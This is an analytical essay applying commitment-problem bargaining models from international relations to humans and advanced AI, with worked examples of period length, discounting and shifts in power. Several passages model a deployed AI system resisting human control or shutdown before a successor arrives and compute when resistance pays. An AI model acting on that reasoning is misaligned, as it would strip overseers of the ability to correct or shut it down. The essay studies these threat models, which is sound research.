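# Period length, discounting and renegotiation frequency in commitment-problem models of AI

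## Bargaining with a party that is growing stronger

A commitment problem arises when two parties both prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. In the standard case, power is shifting from a declining side to a rising side, which will soon have a better chance of winning a fight than it has now, and no court or police force can hold the rising side to today's terms. A few authors have since applied the same reasoning to people and advanced AI systems.

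In this literature, "conflict" broadly means whatever happens when the parties stop cooperating, which need not be a war, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Between people and AI systems, it could mean a halt to development, a shutdown, or a system that resists its operators. Saying what an AI system "prefers" summarises what it reliably does, without implying any view about its inner life.

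### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

In an example from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two people have $100 to divide, and either can start a fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 over fighting. More generally, if one side wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, that side will accept any share above p − c₁, and its opponent will concede anything up to p + c₂. The gap between these figures is c₁ + c₂, so a deal that both prefer to fighting exists whenever fighting costs anything.

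Fighting leaves less to divide, so why do the parties not agree on a division beforehand? Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Superior strength does not explain it, since even a side that is certain to win avoids its own losses by settling. Powell argues that indivisible prizes do not explain it either, because the parties could draw lots at the same odds a fight would give them and avoid the damage. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

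Fearon finds two explanations for war that hold up. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, which can make a deal fail even when both sides are fully informed. Powell argues that it deserves to be taken seriously as a separate cause, since many civil wars continue after several years, when the fighters usually have a fair idea of each other's abilities.

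### A deal that fails

Now let there be two dates, today and tomorrow, with $100 to divide at each. A fight today settles both: the winner takes the full $200, and each side pays $5. The declining side would win today with a chance of three in four, but tomorrow with a chance of only one in three. (These odds come from lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), *National Security Strategy*; the $5 is added here for illustration.)

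The declining side can expect $145 from fighting today, which is three quarters of $200 minus its $5 cost of fighting. To keep the peace, the rising side can hand over at most today's $100. Tomorrow the rising side will be able to fight for an expected $62 or so and will not settle for less, which leaves at most about $38 for the declining side. The declining side fights because peace is worth at most about $138 to it, less than the $145 it expects from fighting.

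Fighting leaves both sides worse off. The declining side gets $145 and the rising side $45, for a total of $190 instead of $200. If the rising side could commit to giving the declining side $100 today and $50 tomorrow, the declining side would get $150 and the rising side would get $50. The rising side may promise this in good faith, but both sides know today that tomorrow it will be able to get more than $50 by force.

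The result depends on the size of the shift and the cost of fighting. If the declining side's chances fell only to one in two, peace would be worth up to $155 to it and the deal would hold. With the original odds, fighting breaks out only if the two sides' combined costs are less than a sixth of the $100 at stake on each date.

Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked later. Assurances that the stronger party will never start a fight therefore do not remove the motive to attack. That motive would also disappear if the declining side could bind itself to fight later rather than make concessions, or if the rising side could give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains,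 as a way of giving away new strength.

It is less clear how often the mechanism causes wars by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear made them more willing to risk war but was not sufficient to cause it.

### Periods, discounting and enforcement

"Today" and "tomorrow" stand for periods, during which terms stay fixed and after which either side can reopen them. A period lasts h years. The per-period shift, Δ, is the change in the rising side's chance of winning from one period to the next.

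The example also treated a dollar tomorrow as equal to a dollar today, an assumption most models drop. The discount rate, ρ, measures how fast future payoffs lose value per year. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a dollar received one period from now. If a period lasts h years, δ = exp(−ρh). At a discount rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 if a period lasts a year, 0.996 if it lasts a month and 0.9999 if it lasts a day. A reader therefore needs to know the period length to judge patience from a discount factor.

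A side's conflict value is what it can expect to get by starting a conflict now, minus what it would lose from the conflict itself. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning grows evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 over two years, and each side permanently loses 0.05 of the flow of benefits if there is a conflict. At the start, the declining side's conflict value is 0.75 of the flow (its 0.8 chance of winning, minus 0.05) and the rising side's is 0.15. Two years later, the values are 0.35 and 0.55. The per-period shift in each side's conflict value is 0.4 if terms stay fixed for two years, 0.2 if they stay fixed for one, and less than 0.02 if the parties can renegotiate every month.

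A self-enforcing deal is one that each side keeps out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Ordinary trade often works this way, since a partner who cheats loses future business. But a party that has won outright no longer needs the other's goodwill. Slantchev cautions that the threat to withdraw future cooperation is much weaker where one side can hope to settle the matter permanently by force.

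With these terms, Fearon's result fits on one line. In his model power jumps once, between the first period and the second, and stays put afterwards. The declining side attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the jump and c is the declining side's one-off cost of war. In words, an attack follows when the coming decline is large relative to the cost of fighting. Powell later put the test in a more general form, which compares the shift within one period with what peace saves. Neither author gives the period a length in calendar time.

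### Which side is declining?

Authors have fitted this model to AI in two different ways, and it matters a good deal which one a reader has in mind.

What might be called the class reading treats AI systems together as the rising side and humans as the declining side. The humans' forceful option is to halt development or shut systems down while they still can. Mohseni formalizes this reading in a two-period model. In the first period, humans and AI have some agreement. Humans can then freeze that agreement by halting the transition to more capable and more independent AI, or let the transition go ahead and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if the later agreement would give them less than the present one, even where some other division of the later gains would have left both parties better off. This wasteful halt would not occur if the AI could commit in advance to a later share,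 or if it cared enough about human welfare. Mohseni is doubtful about commitment devices built late, because they would have to bind a party that may be able to outthink its enforcers, and because their terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

The single-model reading reverses the roles. The declining side is one AI system already in use. Its developer is training a more capable successor and improving its methods of oversight, so whatever chance the system has of resisting control is as good now as it will ever be, and its forceful option is to resist now. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which argues for bargaining with such systems, sets its opening story in March 2028, at a company whose current model has automated software engineering and whose safety staff are rushing to prepare for the next one. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*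 states the underlying worry that an AI system that helps to build its successors is guaranteeing its own replacement.

That essay also concedes that a system might not mind being replaced, for instance if it regarded its successors as good carriers of its own goals. This affects which reading applies. A model whose successors will share its goals has little to lose from being replaced and is better counted as part of the rising class, while one whose goals will disappear with it is the sole member of a declining side.

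Whose patience matters depends on the reading. In the two-date example, the declining side fights only if it values a dollar tomorrow at more than about 82 cents today. Below that figure, it accepts the $100 on offer now. On the class reading, the humans' patience matters, and a government that cares about the distant future has more reason to call a halt than one that looks no further than the next election. On the single-model reading, the AI system's patience matters, and a short-sighted system is safer to bargain with. Evidence that AI systems discount the future steeply would therefore be reassuring about a single model's motive to resist, but it would not change the humans' motive to halt.

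The model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) comes close to the single-model reading and shows how strongly patience can affect the outcome. At each step, an AI system either continues under human control, with some probability of permanent shutdown, or resists, which removes that risk for good but carries a one-off penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, continuing is worth about 50 steps' worth of reward and resisting is worth 99 before the penalty, so the system does better by resisting unless the penalty exceeds about 49. With a discount factor of 0.5, the system does not resist even if the risk is 50% per step and there is no penalty. Saklakov assumes that resistance always succeeds and that the shutdown risk never changes. The humans also cannot offer the system better terms, so the model shows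 a motive for conflict but not that a deal would fail.

It also leaves the length of a step open, which matters a lot here. If a step is a year, a discount factor of 0.99 describes a very patient system with a 1% yearly risk of shutdown. If a step is a day, the same numbers describe a system that values a reward a year away at less than 3% of its full value and has a 97% chance of being off by then.

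### Fast growth as a cause of conflict

The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the fullest argument that commitment problems are likely between humans and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), he adopts the class reading and describes two rounds of bargaining. If the parties make peace in the first round, AI has a better chance of winning in the second, and humans can foresee that they will then receive a smaller share.

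Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI systems. First, companies have a reason to keep investing because model performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Second, some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Third, AI systems may increasingly improve AI systems, with each gain speeding up the next. Sudden jumps worry Goldstein most, because rational parties may be able to manage a gradual shift by bargaining. A quick shift also leaves the declining side little time to build up its strength or reach an accommodation. Some obvious bargains would make matters worse because they shift power themselves. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who grant AI a limited right to self-improvement let it gain some power. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow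 and ruling out recursive self-improvement.

There is a strong case for some shift in power, but a weaker one for sudden jumps. Scaling laws describe smooth progress, and the sudden gains that Goldstein cites are on benchmark tests, whereas the bargaining argument needs sudden gains in the chance of winning a conflict. Goldstein observes in the same paper that there is no obvious way to translate a test score into that chance.

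Goldstein's verbal argument also doesn't specify how long a bargaining round lasts. Goldstein notes that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, but treats this as a reason the outcome of a conflict would be hard to predict, not as a reason the parties might bargain more often. The length of a round matters because the proposed cap limits growth per year, while in these models a deal breaks because of the shift per period. Suppose a regulator held the rising side's gains to 0.2 a year, as in the case above, where conflict would cost the two sides 0.1 of the flow between them. If terms stay fixed for two years at a time, the shift within a period is four times that cost. If the parties renegotiate every month, it is about a sixth of that cost. Slantchev makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the condition for war no longer holds if a given shift is spread over enough rounds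 of bargaining. Only the period length, h, differs between the two calculations, so it is unclear whether the threshold describes something about the world or only the modeller's choice of time step.

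## What shortening the period does to the threshold

The period length enters Powell's test in several places, as its derivation shows. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) considers two states that divide a flow of benefits from territory. The rising side's chance of winning a war is p today, increases by Δ in each of the next several periods and then levels off, and both sides know this. In each period the declining side can attack or propose a division, which the rising side can accept, refuse or answer with an attack. A war permanently ends the bargaining and gives the winner all the benefits, but it also reduces the declining side's payoff by a share d of the flow, and the rising side's by a share r, in every later period.

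### Deriving the condition

Set the benefits from one period at 1. An endless stream of such periods is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If the declining side fights now, it expects to win a fraction 1 − p of that stream and loses d of it, so fighting is worth

(1 − p − d)/(1 − δ).

Now take peace at its most generous. The rising side can hand over everything this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will not accept less than it could then secure by fighting, which is (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ). At best the declining side gets all the rest, so peace is worth no more to it than

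1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ − r)]/(1 − δ).

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

1 − p − d > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p − Δ + r),

and cancelling the common terms leaves Powell's condition:

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

Each term on the right is a gain to the declining side from peace. The rising side can hand over everything this period, including the share p that it could expect to win, and (1 − δ) is the weight of one period in the whole future. The declining side also avoids its own losses from conflict, d. From the next period on, the rising side can accept a little less than its odds of winning, because it would lose r by fighting. The declining side fights if the discounted shift in power exceeds the sum of these gains. When the parties are patient, δ is close to 1 and the first term nearly disappears, so the declining side fights roughly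 when power shifts by more than d + r within one period.

When the condition holds, the game has no peaceful equilibrium. The deal may still fail when the condition does not hold, because the derivation assumes the declining side gets the best possible terms. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, derives a broader condition that also covers slow shifts lasting many periods.

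Powell's general version leaves out the territory and the war. Each side can secure a certain amount whatever the other side does, for example by staging a coup or locking in a policy. The bargaining surplus is the total to be divided minus these two amounts. Bargaining must fail if the amount one side can secure is expected to rise by more than the surplus from one period to the next. Substituting the conflict values from the territorial model gives the inequality above. If power never shifts, this condition for failure cannot hold at any level of patience.

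Powell's 2006 article applies the general version to a war that destroys a fraction of whatever the winner takes. If that fraction is a tenth and the sides are very patient, bargaining must fail once the shift exceeds about 0.11. The threshold is slightly higher than the 0.10 that d + r would give, because here the damage also reduces what a stronger side can win.

### The condition in calendar time

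To put the condition in calendar time, let g be the yearly growth in the rising side's chance of winning, so that Δ = gh. With δ = exp(−ρh), the condition becomes

exp(−ρh)·gh > [1 − exp(−ρh)]p + d + exp(−ρh)·r.

As h shrinks, the left side falls to zero. The right side falls only to d + r, because a conflict does the same damage whether the parties had been meeting yearly or daily. So for any steady growth rate, the condition fails once the period is short enough. When discounting is light, this happens at about h = (d + r)/g years, the time power takes to shift by an amount equal to the damage from a conflict.

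The figures below illustrate this with the earlier case of an even rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over two years. Each side has lasting costs of 0.05, and the discount rate is 5% a year. These inputs are invented.

| Period | δ | Shift per period (Δ) | Left side (δΔ) | Right side | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.905 | 0.400 | 0.362 | 0.114 | Yes |
| Six months | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.104 | No |
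| One month | 0.996 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.101 | No |
| One day | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.100 | No |

The condition fails when the period is shorter than about 6.4 months. These figures set p, the rising side's chance of winning, at its initial value. A higher p makes the right side of the condition slightly larger, so a period that is too short to meet the condition at the start stays too short as p rises.

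The crossing point is sensitive to the growth rate and to the cost of conflict. If power grew twice as fast, the crossing point would fall to about three months. If conflict were twice as costly to each side, it would rise to about 13 months. The discount rate matters much less. Raising it from 1% to 20% a year only moves the crossing point from 6.1 months to 8.2.

The threshold may describe the world or only the modeller's choice of time step. If something holds terms in place for two years, such as a treaty that neither side can leave early, the period is a fact about the parties' situation and the two-year row is the relevant one. Otherwise, that row describes a constraint the parties do not face. The monthly row may then be closer to the truth, but it shows only that Powell's test cannot prove that the deal will fail. Power still shifts by 0.4 over two years, whichever row applies.

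Powell notes that differences in economic growth seem to shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, but adds that plausible values are very hard to determine in such a simple model. Whether a given growth rate is too slow also depends on the length of the period, so this doubt is weak until someone specifies how long states are bound by their terms. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives another reason to suspect that large shifts are rare, because a declining side can often offset part of its loss by spending more on arms.

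### When power moves in jumps

Shorter periods help in the table only because growth is smooth. Suppose instead that the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.6 comes on the day a developer releases a new model. However often the parties meet, power shifts by 0.4 between the last meeting before the release and the first one after it. At that last meeting, the condition holds for all four period lengths in the table.

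For a jump of a given size, the condition becomes easier to satisfy as the period gets shorter, because δ moves toward 1. The left side exceeds the right by 0.25 with two-year periods and by 0.30 with daily ones. A rising side that hands over all the benefits until the next meeting gives up two years' worth in the first case but only a day's worth in the second, so the other side gets much less compensation for the same loss of power. The smallest jump that satisfies the condition falls from about 0.126 with two-year periods to about 0.100 with daily ones. A jump of 0.11 is too small if the parties meet once a year but large enough if they meet every six months. Under smooth growth, shortening the period has the opposite effect.

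If the same rise is split into five releases that add 0.08 each, no single release can satisfy the condition, because 0.08 is below even the lowest threshold. But splitting the rise prevents the condition from holding only if the parties can renegotiate between releases. Half-yearly talks over two years create four periods, so at least one period must contain two or more of the five releases. The shift in that period is at least 0.16, which satisfies the condition.

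A developer could in principle turn one dangerous jump into several harmless steps by releasing a model's abilities in stages. This works only if the model's power in a conflict also grows in stages. If the finished system is already running inside the company, the system's chance of prevailing may have jumped before the first public release.

Whether the declining side knows the date also matters, because Powell's general condition uses the expected shift. If a release worth 0.4 could come on any day and comes once every two years on average, the chance that it falls within the next month is about 4%. The expected shift for that month is then only 0.016, far too small to meet the condition. Once the developer announces a release for next month, the expected shift is the full 0.4. The announcement doesn't change the size of the eventual shift, but the declining side now knows that it will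 lose a lot by waiting one more period.

Goldstein describes the dangerous increases in AI capabilities as "rapid and discontinuous", but these two properties affect Powell's test differently. For the purposes of this test, the parties can offset rapid but smooth growth by renegotiating more often. They cannot offset a discontinuity this way, even if average growth over several years is slow.

The deal itself can also shift power. In Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states divide territory in every period, and the more territory a state holds, the better its odds of winning a war in the next. If those odds change continuously with territory, the states never fight, even though every concession makes a further demand more likely to succeed. Instead, one state takes a series of small slices, each just small enough for the other to accept,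 and the slices shrink toward zero as δ approaches 1. War becomes possible if the odds jump at a particular line, for instance where control of the far side of a river or mountain range brings a sudden military advantage. It also becomes possible if territory can be divided only into fixed units, because patient states may prefer fighting to giving up even the smallest one.

Another kind of shift takes no time. Suppose that a side's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does. If it chooses to talk, it lets its opponent attack first, which would lower its chance of winning by 2f. Powell shows that the same general condition covers this case. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits and both sides are very patient, talks must break down once 2f exceeds about 0.11. Meeting more often does not reduce this shift, because the shift comes from the decision to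 talk and not from the passing of time. An AI system that had to reveal hidden capabilities in order to bargain over them would give up surprise in the same way, whether its agreements lasted a day or a year.

### Costs paid once and costs that last

In the condition derived above, conflict permanently destroys a share of the benefits. In Fearon's models, each side instead suffers a one-time loss, which changes what happens as δ approaches 1. In the territory model, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states, because a one-time loss is negligible next to a future they hardly discount. Powell argues that this result is not robust. If war destroys a lasting share of the benefits, the jump must be relatively large (at least 0.11 when the share is a tenth), and Powell finds jumps that large less plausible than the small ones that rivers and mountains might produce.

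In calendar time, δ can approach 1 for two different reasons, and only one of them makes a one-off cost negligible.

If the parties become more patient, the discount rate ρ falls and a one-off loss matters less to them. At a discount rate of 5% a year, losing one year's benefits once is equivalent to losing 5% of the flow of benefits permanently. At 1%, it is equivalent to losing only 1%. A permanent loss of 5% of the flow remains 5% however patient the parties are.

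Alternatively, the parties may meet more often. Then ρ does not change, and losing one year's benefits is still equivalent to losing 5% of the flow, whether the year is divided into 12 monthly periods or 365 daily ones. With a one-off loss of this size for each side, every figure in the table above stays the same.

A modeller can easily go wrong by defining the cost of conflict as a number of periods' benefits and then shortening the period. If conflict costs each side exactly one period's benefits, moving from yearly to daily periods divides that cost by 365, even though nothing in the world has changed. In the smooth-growth example, the condition then holds at all four period lengths. With daily periods, the left side is about 0.0005, but the right side has fallen to 0.0003. The apparent benefit of frequent meetings disappears because of how the modeller defined the cost.

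Powell notes in a footnote that if war destroys only a fraction of the current period's benefits, the loss goes to zero as the players become more patient. In Powell's model, war therefore destroys all of the current period's benefits and a fraction of all later ones.

Either type of cost could be appropriate for AI. If humans shut systems down and restart them a few months later, most of the loss is a one-off cost. A permanent ban on some kind of AI development, or a conflict that does lasting damage to infrastructure, removes a share of the benefits in every later year. The distinction matters most when the parties are very patient, because a one-off cost then counts for little.

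### Three jobs for one number

In these models, the period length h determines how long terms stay fixed, how much benefit can change hands before renegotiation, and how far power shifts in the meantime. Shortening the period reduces all three, but these reductions do not all move the threshold in the same direction.

While terms are fixed, the rising side cannot demand more and the declining side cannot fight. A long period can therefore hurt the declining side by making it wait until its best chance to fight has passed. A long enough period helps it instead, because the terms outlast the shift in power. In the example, where power levels off after two years, Powell's condition fails again once periods exceed about 16 years, since a side that enjoys all the benefits for that long can tolerate the weak position that follows. The condition therefore fails for a treaty that binds for decades,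 and it also fails for monthly talks, though for a different reason.

Shortening the period does the least to ease the limit on how much can change hands. In one version of the bargaining that Powell analyzes, the rising side makes every offer and so keeps whatever peace saves. The declining side can then expect no more than its conflict value, which is falling. To keep it from fighting, the rising side has to make up for each period's decline out of that period's benefits. Halving the period halves the decline, but it also halves the benefits available to offset it.

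Applying this rule to the smooth-growth example gives a very different result from the table. The rising side would have to hand over about 4.6 times the period's total benefits with two-year periods, and about 4.7 times with monthly or daily periods. It never has that much to give, so the deal fails at every period length. Powell's 2004 condition is harder to satisfy because it assumes the declining side gets all the savings from peace from the next period on. More frequent talks can therefore mean that the condition no longer proves a deal must fail, even though the rising side still can't give enough to make one work.

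The squared term in the condition from Fearon's 1995 article, δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², comes from the same bargaining rule. There too the rising side makes every offer and leaves the declining side with only what it could get by fighting later. For the declining side, keeping the peace today therefore in effect only delays the cost of war by one period, and that delay is worth very little when periods are short.

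Anything that lets the rising side hand over more than one period's benefits makes a deal easier. Powell mentions access to capital markets and aid from third parties. A rising side that could borrow against its future income could pay today what it cannot credibly promise to pay later. The size of the payment would then no longer depend on the length of the period, so the parties could renegotiate often without being limited to small transfers.

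In some settings, one period does serve all three purposes. Powell finds the strongest statistical support for the mechanism in American state politics, where an election shifts power in one step and the winners then control the legislature, including its spending decisions, for a fixed term. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to pass acts making agency policies harder to change when they expected to lose control. Power can shift this far this quickly in a legislature because a few seats can decide whether a party holds a majority or has little influence. Powell cautions that the evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak and the sources of power are less well defined.

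### What could count as a period for AI

People and AI systems have no equivalent of an electoral term. Four intervals might serve instead: a model generation (the time between one leading model's release and the next), a training run, a deployment window (the time a model is in service) and a day of operation. Their actual lengths have to come from the records of deployed systems. The intervals also differ in kind, and none of them does all three jobs.

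| Candidate | Do terms stay fixed? | What can change hands | How power moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | No, the developer can change them at any time | The benefits from one generation of models | Mostly in one step, when the next model arrives |
| Training run | Only until the developer stops or alters the run | Very little, since the new model is not yet in service | Builds up during the run, but counts once the new model can act |
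| Deployment window | Only if the developer commits itself for the whole window | Everything the model can receive while in use | Possibly in several steps, as successors and better oversight arrive |
| Day of operation | Usually | One day's benefits | Hardly at all, except on the day of a release |

A model generation is the best measure of how far power moves, especially on the class reading, where AI systems as a group are the rising side. It is a poor measure of how long terms last, because a government can change the rules between two releases and a developer can change what a model may do from one day to the next. A modeller who sets the period to one generation gets the size of the power shift right but assumes that the parties can exchange a whole generation's benefits before anyone reopens the terms. If the terms can change every week, that assumption makes the deal look somewhat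 safer than it is.

A training run is harder to treat as a period, because training changes how a system behaves, and perhaps what it aims at, so the system that emerges may not keep an agreement its earlier version made. It makes more sense to treat the run as advance notice of a jump. On the single-model reading, where the declining side is a model already in use, a successor in training serves as the announced release, and the model in use has a rough date after which its position will be worse.

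The deployment window limits what that same model can receive while in service, so a developer who wanted to compensate it would have to do so within the window or make a promise that lasts beyond it. But several shifts in power may occur within one window, because the developer can introduce better monitoring or a stronger model long before it withdraws the old one. Treating the window as one period adds these shifts together, just as two-year terms did with the five smaller releases. It also assumes that the model could not resist at any point between the window's start and end, which may well be false.

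A period of one day probably best matches how often the terms could change, since a developer can revise instructions and permissions overnight. Under smooth growth, Powell's condition is far from being met with a period this short. However, a single day's benefits also leave very little to bargain with. And if power moves mainly at releases, setting terms daily does not spread the shift out. If a single release in two years shifts power by 0.4, the condition holds only on the last of the 730 days before the release.

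## Slow growth that adds up

With monthly talks, the smooth-growth example does not meet Powell's condition, but the rising side's chance of winning still climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 over two years, and the declining side can foresee this. Krainin shows that this expected cumulative shift can be enough to make a deal fail, even when no single period's shift comes close to Powell's threshold.

Krainin argues that a slow shift in power can also cause war if it goes on for long enough. This bears on an old disagreement about the causes of war. Power Transition Theory, associated with A.F.K. Organski, blames major wars on differences in national growth that play out over decades. Commitment models seemed to need a more sudden shift. In a model of factions competing to control a state, for example, Powell (2012) finds that they fight when power shifts rapidly and cut deals when it shifts slowly or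 not at all.

### Looking more than one period ahead

The proof extends Powell's comparison to a later date. Set the benefits from each period at 1 again, and pick any future period, n periods from now. If peace lasts until then, the declining side can at best take everything in the meantime, which is worth

(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

In period n, the rising side could fight and secure (pₙ − r)/(1 − δ), where pₙ is its chance of winning at that point and r is its lasting loss from conflict. It will not accept a peace worth less. The declining side can have the rest, (1 − pₙ + r)/(1 − δ), but has to wait n periods for it, so its value today is smaller by a factor of δⁿ. Adding the two parts together, peace is worth no more to the declining side than

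[1 − δⁿ(pₙ − r)]/(1 − δ).

Fighting now is worth (1 − p₀ − d)/(1 − δ), as before. This is the larger amount if

δⁿ(pₙ − r) > p₀ + d.

If the inequality holds for even one future period, the declining side would rather fight at once than accept any lasting peace, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. This cumulative condition reduces to Powell's one-period condition when n = 1. For larger n, the path power takes from p₀ to pₙ doesn't matter.

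Krainin writes the cost of conflict differently. In place of separate losses d and r, conflict destroys a single fraction c of the benefits, whoever wins, so each side expects to lose in proportion to its chance of winning. In that notation the condition is

δⁿ(1 − c)pₙ > c + (1 − c)p₀.

Suppose δ is 0.96, c is 20%, and the rising side starts with a one-in-three chance of winning. The one-period condition holds only if that chance grows by about 82% in a single period, to roughly 0.61. Over 12 periods, growth of about 9% a period is enough. Because this growth is relative to the current chance, it adds only 0.03 in the first period and 0.08 in the twelfth, both well below the 0.2 that a conflict would destroy.

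The rising side grows slowly in this illustration, but after 12 periods it has about a 95% chance of winning. The condition requires a shift this large because the declining side can collect all the benefits in the meantime, and because 12 periods of discounting reduce the value of its later losses by almost two fifths. With the same inputs, a shift that takes more than 13 periods can't satisfy the condition, even if it ends in certain victory.

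### Why Krainin and Powell disagree

Powell's 1999 book, *In the Shadow of Power*, holds that war follows only if the shift in power within one period exceeds the combined costs of fighting. Powell therefore doubts that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause war. In the 2004 article, Powell proves only that bargaining must fail when the shift is that large. This leaves open whether bargaining can also fail when the shift is smaller, and Krainin shows that it can.

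The disagreement is about what the rising side can claim after the first period. In Powell's comparison, the declining side can keep everything beyond what the rising side could get by fighting at that moment. That is correct if growth then stops. If growth continues, the rising side can do better by waiting until it is even stronger.

In the smooth-growth example with monthly periods, the rising side's chance of winning is about 0.217 after one month, so it could secure about 0.17 of the flow by fighting then. By Powell's calculation, the declining side could keep the other 0.83, more than the 0.75 it expects from fighting now. But the rising side can also wait another 23 months and then secure 0.55, which is worth about 0.50 after discounting. The declining side can therefore keep at most about 0.50, so it does better by fighting now.

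Krainin remarks that a one-period test cannot capture a shift in power as the period shrinks. A shift that takes three years also takes 36 months, and whether a model predicts war should not depend on the choice of unit.

### The condition in calendar time

If s is the number of years until the later date, the cumulative condition becomes

exp(−ρs)(p(s) − r) > p(0) + d for some later date s.

The inequality no longer contains the period length, h. In the smooth-growth example, the left side at two years is 0.905 × 0.55, or about 0.50, and the right side is 0.25, so the deal fails by a wide margin whether the parties meet yearly, monthly or daily.

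The period still determines which dates count, because date s counts only if the rising side is free to reopen the terms then. A treaty that binds both sides past date s removes that date. Halving the period keeps all the old dates and adds new ones between them, so renegotiating more often can't make a deal work if the cumulative condition already rules it out.

Under the cumulative condition, the 6.4-month crossing point from Powell's test is how far ahead the declining side has to foresee the growth in power. It had seemed to be the longest safe gap between meetings. If both sides know that power will keep growing at 0.2 a year for at least 6.4 months, meeting more often does not help.

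Splitting one large release into five smaller ones doesn't help under the cumulative condition either. In Powell's test, five steps of 0.08 were harmless as long as the parties could renegotiate between them. The cumulative condition depends only on the level reached by a given date, which is still 0.6.

Keeping the release date uncertain doesn't help much either. A release worth 0.4 that comes once every two years on average is unlikely to arrive in any given month, but it has about a 63% chance of arriving within two years. The rising side's expected chance of winning at the end of those two years is therefore about 0.45, and the left side of the condition is about 0.36, still well above 0.25.

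Slower growth helps, but only if it is much slower. The table spreads the same rise, from 0.2 to 0.6, over longer and longer times. The costs and the discount rate are unchanged, so the left side has to exceed 0.25 in every row.

| Time the rise takes | Growth per year | Left side at its highest | Cumulative condition | One-period condition, yearly periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.200 | 0.50 | Holds | Holds |
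| 5 years | 0.080 | 0.43 | Holds | Fails |
| 10 years | 0.040 | 0.33 | Holds | Fails |
| 15 years | 0.027 | 0.26 | Holds | Fails |
| 20 years | 0.020 | 0.21 | Fails | Fails |

The cumulative condition stops holding once the rise is spread over about 16 years, or about 0.025 a year. That is a quarter of the 0.1 that the two sides together would lose from conflict. This weakens Powell's doubt about economic growth, since a shift of a few percentage points a year can meet the condition if both sides expect it to continue for over a decade. The condition also fails if the declining side discounts the future heavily enough.

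A yearly growth limit of the kind Goldstein proposes makes more sense under this condition than under Powell's, because the limit and this condition are both stated in calendar time. But the limit would have to be much stricter than the cap of 0.2 a year considered earlier, which is about eight times too high with these inputs.

Krainin also infers that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose both sides know that the whole rise will come in one jump 20 years from now. The left side of the condition is only about 0.20 today, so the condition does not hold. It will hold in a little over four years, when the jump is less than 16 years away. Once it holds, the declining side prefers fighting immediately to permanent peace, but it may do even better by collecting concessions for years and fighting just before the jump. A long period of peaceful bargaining is therefore weak evidence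 that a deal will last.

### Paying more than the current flow

The cumulative condition assumes that the rising side can hand over each period's benefits only as they arrive. Powell finds the same limit in models of coups, revolutions and civil wars. Buying off an opponent takes a "concession phase" of several periods, and the side making the concessions is likely to regain its strength before the phase ends. In a model by Acemoglu and Robinson, a poor majority that faces a coup during an economic crisis would have to promise the rich low taxes for longer than the crisis lasts. Once the economy recovers, the threat of a coup disappears and the majority no longer has a reason to keep taxes low.

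The size of the shortfall shows how much this assumption matters. In the smooth-growth example, the declining side expects 0.75 of the flow from fighting and at most 0.50 from peace. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gap of 0.25 is worth about five years of the total benefits. The rising side would have to transfer that much on top of everything it gives up in the first two years.

It could afford such a payment because its remaining share would still be worth about five years of total benefits, compared with three if the parties fought. The deal fails because the money arrives too late, so a loan would solve the problem.

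On the class reading, it is hard to see who would lend to AI systems as a group, since the lender would have to collect from a party that is outgrowing everyone else. On the single-model reading, the rising side is a developer, which can raise money in the usual ways but would then have difficulty putting the payment where it could not later take it back.

### Bargaining over power itself

The condition also takes the growth of power as given, but if that growth is what ruins the deal, the rising side could offer to grow less. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) builds this option into a two-period model. Each offer divides both the benefits and the military resources that will determine the odds in the next period. The sides can divide those resources as finely as they like, and the odds change smoothly with the division.

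Chadefaux proves that every equilibrium of this game is peaceful, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The rising side gives up enough strength now that it will have no reason to demand too much later. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power cannot by itself explain a war, and that something must also have prevented the parties from bargaining over the shift.

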